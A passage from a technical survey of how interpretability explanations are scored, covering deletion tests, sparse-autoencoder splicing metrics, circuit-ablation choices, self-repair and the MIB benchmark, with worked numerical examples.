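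To test its score, *F-Fidelity* degraded an explainer step by step with random changes, so the correct ranking of the resulting versions was known in advance. The score recovered that ranking better than existing scores did on images, time series and text. This shows that the score detects noise in an explanation, but the experiment did not test noise-free explanations that are false, such as "x2". Fine-tuning may hide those errors, because a model that sometimes receives x2 without x1 may learn to use x2.

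### Which procedures test the original model

The schemes differ in how much of the original model they leave unchanged, which largely determines whether they can show that "x1" is the faithful explanation.

| Procedure | Model behind the score | Can it tell "x1" from "x2"? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with zeros | Original | Yes |
| ROAD | Original | Not if x2 is next to x1 and the imputation copies its value |
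| ROAR; keep and retrain | New model | No |
| KAFT-C | Original hidden layers, new final layer | Only if the hidden layers discard x2 |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuned copy | Not if fine-tuning teaches the copy to use x2 |

Attention masking and the test by Huang and Chan also leave the weights unchanged. These procedures can give wrong results, but they test the original model rather than a retrained one. They are therefore a better starting point than retraining for someone who wants to know what a deployed model computes, provided that the evaluator tries several substitutes for the removed inputs and compares each result with random removal.

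Another option is to adapt the model before anyone uses it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on texts with some tokens masked, so that it can handle masked inputs. Accuracy did not fall on any of the study's 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were within the model's training distribution. If the developer deploys this version, a deletion test measures the model that people use, on inputs it can handle. The method cannot explain an existing model, because fine-tuning on masked texts may change which words the model relies on.

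## Replacing an activation with its reconstruction and measuring the loss

Deletion tests score explanations of a model's inputs. To score an SAE's explanation of an activation, researchers use splicing, where they replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's loss. This shows how well the rest of the model works with the reconstruction alone.

### Three runs and three scores

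*Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, sets out the procedure as three runs of the model on the same texts:

1. Run the intact model and record its average loss.
2. Run it again, but at the chosen layer replace each activation with its SAE reconstruction, and record the loss.
3. Run it a third time with the activations at that layer ablated, and record the loss.

The score is the share of the damage from ablation that the reconstruction avoids:

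loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0 means that it increases the loss as much as the ablation value does. The score can be negative, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, if the reconstruction increases the loss more than ablation does.

The KL score has the same form but compares whole output distributions:

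KL score = 1 − KL(intact‖spliced) / KL(intact‖ablated)

The fraction of variance explained compares activations directly, so it does not require running the later layers. *SharedSAE* (2026) computes it over all the tokens in a sample, with h̄ as the mean activation:

variance unexplained = (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖²)

variance explained = 1 − variance unexplained

An SAE that always output the mean activation would score 0 on variance explained.

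The two invented splices from the film example show how the output scores can conflict. Suppose ablating the layer gives "bad" a probability of 0.2, "good" 0.2 and the other tokens 0.6, and the actual next word is "bad".

| Run | "bad" | "good" | Other tokens | Loss | Loss recovered | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Splice A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
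| Splice B | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Ablated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |

Loss recovered favours splice B and the KL score favours splice A, as with the plain loss and KL divergence. The KL score penalises every departure from the model's output, and only the loss shows whether the new prediction is better or worse. Variance explained can detect errors in parts of the activation that had no effect on these texts but might matter on others. However, it weights errors by their size and ignores their effect on the output.

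*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared variance explained with the rise in loss for SAEs at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the rise in loss.

Explained variance and loss can also favour different SAEs. *ReSAE* (2026) tested a new SAE design by replacing activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once with their reconstructions. The new SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level. But they gave lower loss when each SAE reconstructed the intact model's activation, reaching 2.398 with 320 active latents, against 2.260 for the intact model. In a second test, each SAE received activations altered by the replacements at earlier layers. Ordinary SAEs then gave lower loss when few latents were active,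 and the new SAEs did better only with 160 and 320 active latents.

### How the ablation run sets the scale

Suppose a model has an intact loss of 2.40 and a spliced loss of 2.60. If ablating the layer raises the loss to 12.40, then

loss recovered = (12.40 − 2.60) / (12.40 − 2.40) = 0.98

Now suppose that splicing at a less critical layer does the same damage, but ablating that layer raises the loss only to 3.40. Then

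loss recovered = (3.40 − 2.60) / (3.40 − 2.40) = 0.80

The spliced model predicts text equally well in both cases. The first score is higher only because the model depends more on that layer.

The choice of ablation value can cause the same discrepancy at a single layer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the activation with zeros, while *SharedSAE* uses the mean activation. If zeros give a loss of 12.40 and the mean gives 3.40, the same SAE can score 0.98 with zeros and 0.80 with the mean. Before comparing two scores, readers need to know the ablation value and how much the reconstruction raises the loss, which is 0.20 here.

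### Converting the lost loss into compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposes expressing the spliced model's loss in terms of pretraining compute, an alternative that does not depend on ablation. Language models trained with more compute generally have lower loss, and the relationship is fairly regular within one family of models, so an evaluator can look up how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one.

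Suppose each tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 0.20 in the invented model's family. The spliced model, with a loss of 2.60, then predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This is true for both layers in the example, although one scored 0.98 on loss recovered and the other 0.80.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the activations there with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with roughly 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The result is now of historical interest, since it covers one SAE on a model released in 2023, but it showed that a seemingly small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in pretraining compute.

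Converting a spliced model's loss into an equivalent amount of training compute requires loss figures for comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which outside researchers often lack. The conversion also compares only average losses. A spliced model and a smaller model could both have a loss of 2.60 but make quite different mistakes.

### Changes that an average hides

Loss recovered is computed from the average loss, so increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others. If a splice raises the loss by 0.5 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, the average stays the same and loss recovered is 1, even though every prediction has changed. The KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions cannot cancel in this way because it is never negative on any token.

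Averaging can still hide local failures, whichever score one uses. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) study SAEs applied to a model some of whose weights have been removed, where latents can stop working properly without much effect on the aggregate scores. They warn that a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly if the others compensate.

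Loss recovered can exceed 1. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE that uses gradients to find, for each token, the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction, then reconstructs the activation at that layer. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, splicing in the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20, and loss recovered was 1.03. But the output was further from the intact model's, with a KL divergence of 495, against 109 for a standard SAE that also keeps a fixed number of active latents.

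Zeng and colleagues then retrained the decoder to bring the spliced output closer to the intact model's output. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98. The splice, which had previously lowered the loss, now raised it by 0.07, and loss recovered was 0.99.

The loss fell by 0.197 when the method used the true next token to choose the layer. It fell by 0.206 when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, which suggests that the improvement did not come from leaked answers. They attribute the improvement to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. When they added those parts back to the reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.33.

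They argue that the KL divergence is high because the predictions are sharper, not because the reconstruction is corrupted. That may well be right, but it does not make the reconstruction more faithful. A part of an activation that makes the model's predictions worse is still part of what the model computes, so a reconstruction that omits it describes a different model that predicts better. When measuring faithfulness, a loss recovered above 1 is therefore a reason to check the KL divergence.

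### Equal error, different information

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations with equal squared error and equal L0 but preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this for linear probes in Proposition 1 of *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, which shows that each of two such reconstructions can preserve some readout better than the other does.

Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) on one text and (0, 1) on another. One SAE reconstructs these as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both SAEs use one latent per text and have a total squared error of 0.25.

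Suppose we train a probe to output 1 on the first text and 0 on the second, with a penalty of strength 0.5 to keep its weights small. The probe outputs 0.5 on the first text when trained on the original activations or the second SAE's reconstructions, but 0.69 when trained on the first SAE's. If we swap the targets, the second SAE causes the distortion instead. We can't tell from the squared error and L0 which readout has changed.

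Deshpande also trained SAEs to preserve such readouts in GPT-2 small. In three paired comparisons with ordinary SAEs, the new ones reduced the average distortion of probe predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, with slightly lower reconstruction error. In a test on natural text, their average KL divergence was not meaningfully worse. However, they did worse on a standard task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An average over natural text can therefore miss damage to a specific ability.

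A reconstruction can preserve information for a probe without preserving it in a form the model can use, because researchers can retrain a probe while the model's later layers stay fixed. Rotating all the activations in the same way would leave the predictions of retrained probes of this kind unchanged, but the later layers would receive vectors they could not process correctly. Deshpande therefore kept ordinary reconstruction error in the training loss.

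### Very large activations

Variance explained has a further weakness in models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions and often at only a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer. This direction is called the first principal component, or PC1. If w is its share of the variance, then

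total unexplained = w · (unexplained share along PC1) + (1 − w) · (unexplained share elsewhere)

For example, if PC1 accounts for a fraction w = 0.99 of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance leaves only 0.01 · 0.30 = 0.003 of the total unexplained, so its variance explained is 99.7%.

A high score for total variance explained can also hide large errors in real SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times larger outside PC1 than overall.

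One correction is to remove PC1 before training an SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and reduced the rise in loss from splicing by up to 44% across the affected models. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but does not always work. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Normalising the activations also reduces the problem in some published SAEs. The safest practice is to report the error outside PC1 separately.

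PC1 also affects how splicing ranks latents. Researchers often set one latent to zero in the reconstruction and use the rise in loss to measure its importance. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents ranked most important had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan explain that several latents can rebuild PC1 together while their contributions in other directions cancel. When one is removed, the remaining contributions no longer fully cancel, so the loss rises even if that latent represents nothing distinctive in the model.

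### What the leftover error does

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the reconstruction error h − ĥ affects the model like random noise of the same size. He compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the film example, the SAE rebuilds (3.0, 0.5) as (2.8, 0), which is 0.54 away, so the random point would also be 0.54 from (3.0, 0.5). The SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities more than the random points did, with KL divergences about 2 to 4.5 times as high, so Gurnee called the errors pathological.

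Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction may be one that the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim tried two more realistic baselines at the same distance, using the difference between two real activations from other texts for one and the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations for the other. These perturbations generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors. The comparison varied by layer, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 small the effects were nearly the same.

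The newer result removes most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological, but it does not make them harmless. A difference between two unrelated texts can carry a lot of information, and an error that does similar damage still changes the model's predictions.

The reconstruction errors are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. Averaging over more text therefore estimates the increase in loss more precisely, but does not cancel out systematic omissions.

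*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tests whether vectors built from latents behave like real activations. It replaced the active latents of a real activation with others that are active about equally often, and the model responded noticeably differently to the resulting vectors. Choosing latents whose directions also had realistic angles to one another brought the model's response closer to normal, but small disturbances to these vectors still affected the later layers sooner than disturbances to a real activation did. Matching L0 and the sizes of the latents is therefore not enough to produce a realistic internal state.

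### Training on the output

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much an SAE changes the model's output, the SAE can be trained to reduce that change directly. Dan Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs, which minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and the model with the SAE spliced in, while keeping few latents active. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs can have a low KL divergence despite a large reconstruction error.

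This test can miss reconstruction errors because different activations can lead to the same output. Suppose the later layers add the two numbers in an activation and predict "bad" if the total is high. If an SAE reconstructed (3.0, 0.5) as (0.5, 3.0), the output would be identical and the KL divergence would be zero, but the squared error would be 12.5. If the first number represents a harsh judgement and the second a slow plot, the reconstruction would wrongly attribute the prediction to the slow plot. It would preserve the output (behavioural fidelity) but not the intermediate state that produced it (mechanistic faithfulness).

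Braun and colleagues also proposed a version that penalises reconstruction errors at later layers, which makes it harder for a reconstruction to produce the same output through different intermediate computations. It constrains these computations only at the layers where it measures the error, but is still a considerable improvement on checking the output alone.

Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end SAEs to find directions that influence predictions more strongly, but their results did not show this. They compared three SAEs with an L0 of about 30 by moving activations along the directions of individual latents. The basic end-to-end SAE's latents had the least effect on the output. When activations were moved only a short distance, the ordinary SAE's latents had more effect than those of the end-to-end SAE with the later-layer penalty. Lee and Heimersheim caution that comparing SAEs at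 equal L0 may not be fair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

Training on the KL divergence also makes the KL score less useful as a test, for the same reason that a high insertion score is weak evidence for an explainer trained on insertion curves.

### A certificate for predictions

All of these scores describe the texts in the test sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*) derive a statistical guarantee for new texts from the same source. The guarantee is an upper limit on the intact model's expected loss, calculated from measurements of the spliced model. They consider the limit informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

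They first run the SAE on calibration texts and collect every latent that becomes active into a pool. On separate test texts, they measure three quantities:

- Proxy loss is the loss of the spliced model when the SAE may use only latents from the pool.
- The loss gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the intact model and the model with the unrestricted SAE.
- The mismatch rate is how often the SAE would use a latent outside the pool.

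With high probability,

intact model's expected loss ≤ proxy loss + loss gap + Δ · mismatch rate + sampling margin

Here Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep it finite by averaging the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. The sampling margin shrinks as the number of test texts grows. The loss gap uses absolute differences, so a rise in loss on one text cannot cancel a fall on another, but changes can still cancel within a 32-token text.

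The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The lowest possible limit is the value without the sampling margin. Losses and KL divergences are in bits.

| Layer | Proxy loss | Loss gap | Mismatch rate | Lowest possible limit | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 12.05 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 11.14 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 7.70 | 15% |
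| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 5.93 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 3.87 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 2.96 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 3.06 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 1.11 | 67% |

No amount of test data could bring the limit below 16.97 bits at layers 4 to 16, but the later layers can pass. Under a stricter version of the certificate, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, layer 20 needed about 450,000 test texts, while layer 30 passed at 10,000, the smallest number in this comparison.

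Later layers have an advantage partly because less of the network comes after them to amplify an error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the intact and spliced activations through the next few layers and found that the later SAEs also started with smaller errors. The advantage is not general, since the basic certificate hardly varied between layers in GPT-2 Small.

The Llama-3-8B results do not establish how good the published SAEs are, because the experiment allowed only 64 latents per token and those SAEs were designed to use 192. In finer-grained tests at layer 30, which started from smaller samples, the stricter certificate needed about 5,000 test texts with 64 latents and about 1,000 with 128.

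A splice can also pass while predicting much worse than the intact model. The intact model's loss is 5.29 bits, and the proxy loss is higher by roughly the loss gap. The certificate adds the loss gap again, so the lowest possible limit is about 5.29 bits plus twice the gap, plus a usually small term for mismatch. A splice could therefore add more than 5 bits to the average loss and still pass if the mismatch rate were low enough. Layer 20 passes even though the spliced model's top prediction matches the intact model's only 36% of the time.

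The ranking of layers also depends on the measure. Layer 28 has a slightly lower proxy loss than layer 24 but a higher KL divergence. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, splicing at layer 24 lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and splicing at layer 30 lowered it by 8.6, even though layer 30 has a much better certificate.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate covers predictive behaviour and not the meaning or causal role of individual latents. When they moved each latent's value to a different, randomly assigned latent before decoding, the loss gap rose sharply in all three models they studied, so the reconstruction depends on which latents are active and not only on how many. They acknowledge that an SAE whose latents had no interpretable meaning could be just as sensitive to that shuffle.

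## Ablating everything outside a claimed circuit

Splicing tests one part of a model, but a claim that a circuit performs a task also implies that the rest of the model hardly matters to that task. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task.

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small identifies Mary as the recipient of the drink in the earlier example about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Their circuit consists of attention heads, the separate units within an attention module. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and other heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

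### One circuit, two scores

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a task score m. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one, averaged over the prompts.
2. Run the intact model M and record m(M).
3. Ablate every component and record m(∅), the score of the empty circuit.
4. Ablate everything except the circuit C and record m(C).

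The normalised score has the same form as loss recovered:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the intact model's task score. Wang and colleagues instead divided m(C) by m(M). The intact model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so they reported 87%. The two formulas agree only if the fully ablated model scores zero.

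The film review, where "bad" is the right answer and "good" is the wrong one, can also show how the ablation value affects the result. Suppose the circuit adds 6 to the logit difference on this review and 0 on average over many reviews. One head outside the circuit always pushes towards "good", adding −1 on this review and −2 on average. Nothing else affects the logit difference, which is the sum of these contributions.

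| Ablation value | Intact | All ablated | Only the circuit kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | −2 | 4 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Zero | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6/5 = 1.20 |

The circuit does the same thing in both tests. It scores above 1 with zero ablation because zeroing disables a head that was working against the right answer. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If the goal is to match the model, a score of 1.20 is as far off as 0.80.

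### Six choices behind the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that an evaluator has to make:

- Granularity is the size of the parts. A circuit can consist of layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons or SAE latents.
- The component type can be a node, an edge or a branch. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. A branch is a complete path from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this option is often impractical.
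- The ablation value can be zero, random noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt. Using another prompt's value (resample ablation) is the same operation as an interchange intervention. It and the mean remove only information that varies between prompts.
- The evaluator can ablate at every token position, or treat a head as part of the circuit only at the positions where the circuit says it acts.
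- The direction can be destructive, which means running the normal prompt and overwriting values, or restorative, which means running an altered prompt and putting the original values back.
- The set to overwrite can be the circuit or everything outside it.

The last two choices combine into four tests. Destroying the rest of the model should leave performance intact, and destroying the circuit should ruin it. On an altered prompt, restoring the circuit should bring performance back, and restoring the rest should not. Restoring the circuit is a less strict test than destroying the rest, because the restored information can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

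They then re-scored three published circuits. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole heads at specified positions. Ablating edges at those positions gave a median score well over 100%, which is worrying because this version best matches the claimed circuit. Scores were lower with resampling than with the mean, and lower when ablating at every position than at only the specified ones. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

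The score even depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On the real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

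The second circuit completes the argument list in a Python docstring, in a small model with four attention layers. With edge ablation, it did much better when the substitute values were means than when they came from another prompt. Its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept its heads only at their stated positions, so the heads probably also matter at other positions in the text.

The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy near 33%, the chance level. Resampling the whole model reduced accuracy to 0%, because the substitute always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the original study was meant only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute it.

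They also tested a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but resampling leaves it unchanged, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study had judged three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when judged against the resampling circuit.

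Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. An IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all if activations outside it are replaced with zeros, but it only has to pick the right name if they are replaced with a mean. The claim being tested settles some choices. A claim about edges calls for edge ablation, and a claim about positions calls for ablation at those positions. For the remaining choices, it is practical to report results for several options. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports one removal test and two directions of patching for fixed sets of heads.

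A stricter test called causal scrubbing also checks what each part is claimed to do. If a node is said to detect even numbers, replacing its value on one even number with its value on another should not change the model's output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation because even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions proved much harder to satisfy. It concedes that its circuits are not maximally faithful.

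### Choosing the least damaging substitute

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to make the choice of ablation value non-arbitrary. They distinguish two ways a substitute value does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of that deletion is what the evaluator wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, by making later layers treat the prompt as a different one or by putting them in a state that never occurred in training.

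Their solution is to replace a component's value with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the output with a written in and the intact output

Suppose a component has the value 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the rest, and the model outputs the square of that value, 1 or 9. Damage in the table is the average squared change in the output.

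| Substitute | Model's output | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Value from a random prompt | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Mean (2) | 4 | 17 |
| Optimal constant (2.24) | 5 | 16 |

No substitute chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage than optimal ablation, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from other such substitutes to spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

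Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Li and Janson also tested Wang and colleagues' hand-built IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson count the smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation because they assume that a circuit built from detailed study of the model contains the important parts.

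Optimal ablation is the most principled of these substitutes for measuring how much a component's information matters. It still depends on the prompts, because the constant is optimal only for the chosen task and can supply information common to all of that task's prompts. It is also lenient, because the evaluator tunes the constants to bring the circuit's output close to the model's. Scores under optimal ablation are therefore not comparable with scores under mean ablation.

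### Backups that a faithful circuit can leave out

Suppose that a model has two separate routes to the right answer and either is enough, like the earlier OR model with two inputs. A circuit containing only route A gives the right answer, so its faithfulness is perfect even though route B is missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. For a set K of components taken from the circuit,

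incompleteness(K) = | m(C without K) − m(M without K) |

If a circuit is complete, removing any set K of its components from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two with similar scores. The incompleteness for K is the absolute difference between those scores. For example, if the model has two routes, A and B, that each score 1 alone, and the circuit contains only A, then removing A leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the model with a score of 1, so the incompleteness is 1.

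Minimality guards against padding. Each component v in the circuit must make a difference after the removal of some set K of other components:

minimality(v) = | m(C without K) − m(C without K and v) |

If a circuit contains both routes, removing a part that A needs doesn't change the score while B is intact. If K is B, then B has already been removed, and removing that part of A lowers the score from 1 to 0, which shows that the part belongs in the circuit.

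GPT-2 small does contain such backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They found that eight other heads, the backup name movers, made up for the loss. These heads add little while the name movers work, so a simpler circuit without them was about as faithful as the full circuit. However, the simpler circuit proved incomplete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads.

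The full circuit passed those checks but failed a harder one. There are far too many possible sets K to try them all, so Wang and colleagues also searched greedily for the sets with the highest incompleteness. They found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

This kind of compensation is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates how to measure it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

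Methods that find circuits have trouble with backups because most of them test one component at a time. If either of two routes is enough, removing one has no effect. Restoring one on an altered prompt reveals it, but restoring only one fails when both are necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses these failures in terms of logic gates and finds that methods relying on linear estimates miss some gates entirely.

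Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups directly. The analyst names a set S, such as the name movers, and the method ranks every other component u by

score(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

In the example with two routes, if S is route A, route B scores 1 − 0 = 1 and an irrelevant component scores 0. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete IOI circuit reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, someone must already know which components to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the backups worse than chance.

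Whether a backup belongs in the explanation depends on what it does when nothing is broken. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are already active. They adjusted the signal in one or two important neurons in steps, on a task of judging statements true or false, and measured how much each later component then contributed to the right answer:

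contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 without the signal and 2 with the opposite signal. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though ablation seems to switch on a backup. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation each set λ to a value that the evaluator has not checked.

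Of 81 later components in four models, 68 responded significantly in this way, and 52 of those had a negative γ. So did seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 small. The straight line holds only for λ between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues also picked the 81 components because they write words related to truth or falsity. Where the rule holds, a faithful account of the intact model has to include these components, because they work against the answer on every run. An account of one normal run can leave out a truly dormant backup, but a prediction of how the model responds to an edit has to include it.

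### Circuits made of latents

Attention heads often do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit of heads can be faithful and still hard to read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and split each activation exactly into

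h = ĥ + error

The circuit's nodes are individual latents and error vectors. In the film example, the activation (3.0, 0.5) is the sum of the latent's contribution, (2.8, 0), and an error of (0.2, 0.5). A circuit that keeps every latent and error reproduces the intact model perfectly, even if the SAEs are poor.

Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect with gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold and replaced the values of the rest with their means. The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must be singular. They scored circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier components mostly respond to specific words, which differ between the training and test prompts. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

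Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is not entirely fair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing them from attention and MLP outputs did less harm, and *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern. So when a faithful circuit includes error nodes, part of the computation has been located but not explained. Readers need the score both with and without those nodes to know how much of the behaviour the labelled latents account for.

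To test completeness, Marks and colleagues removed the circuit and scored the rest of the model. The score should be close to 0 if the circuit is complete. This is the incompleteness test of Wang and colleagues with K, the set of removed components, equal to the whole circuit. Removing a few latents eliminated the model's performance on the task even with every error node in place, which supports the claim that the latents are necessary.

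Small circuits are easier to read but less faithful. Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit by hand for sentences like the one about the athlete. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit describes a plausible route for information about whether the subject is singular or plural to reach the verb, but most of the model's performance on the task depends on nodes outside it.

### A benchmark for methods that find circuits

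Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare methods. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed altered partner, which supplies the ablation values. A method must produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. If f(k) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

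CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, from k = 0 to 1

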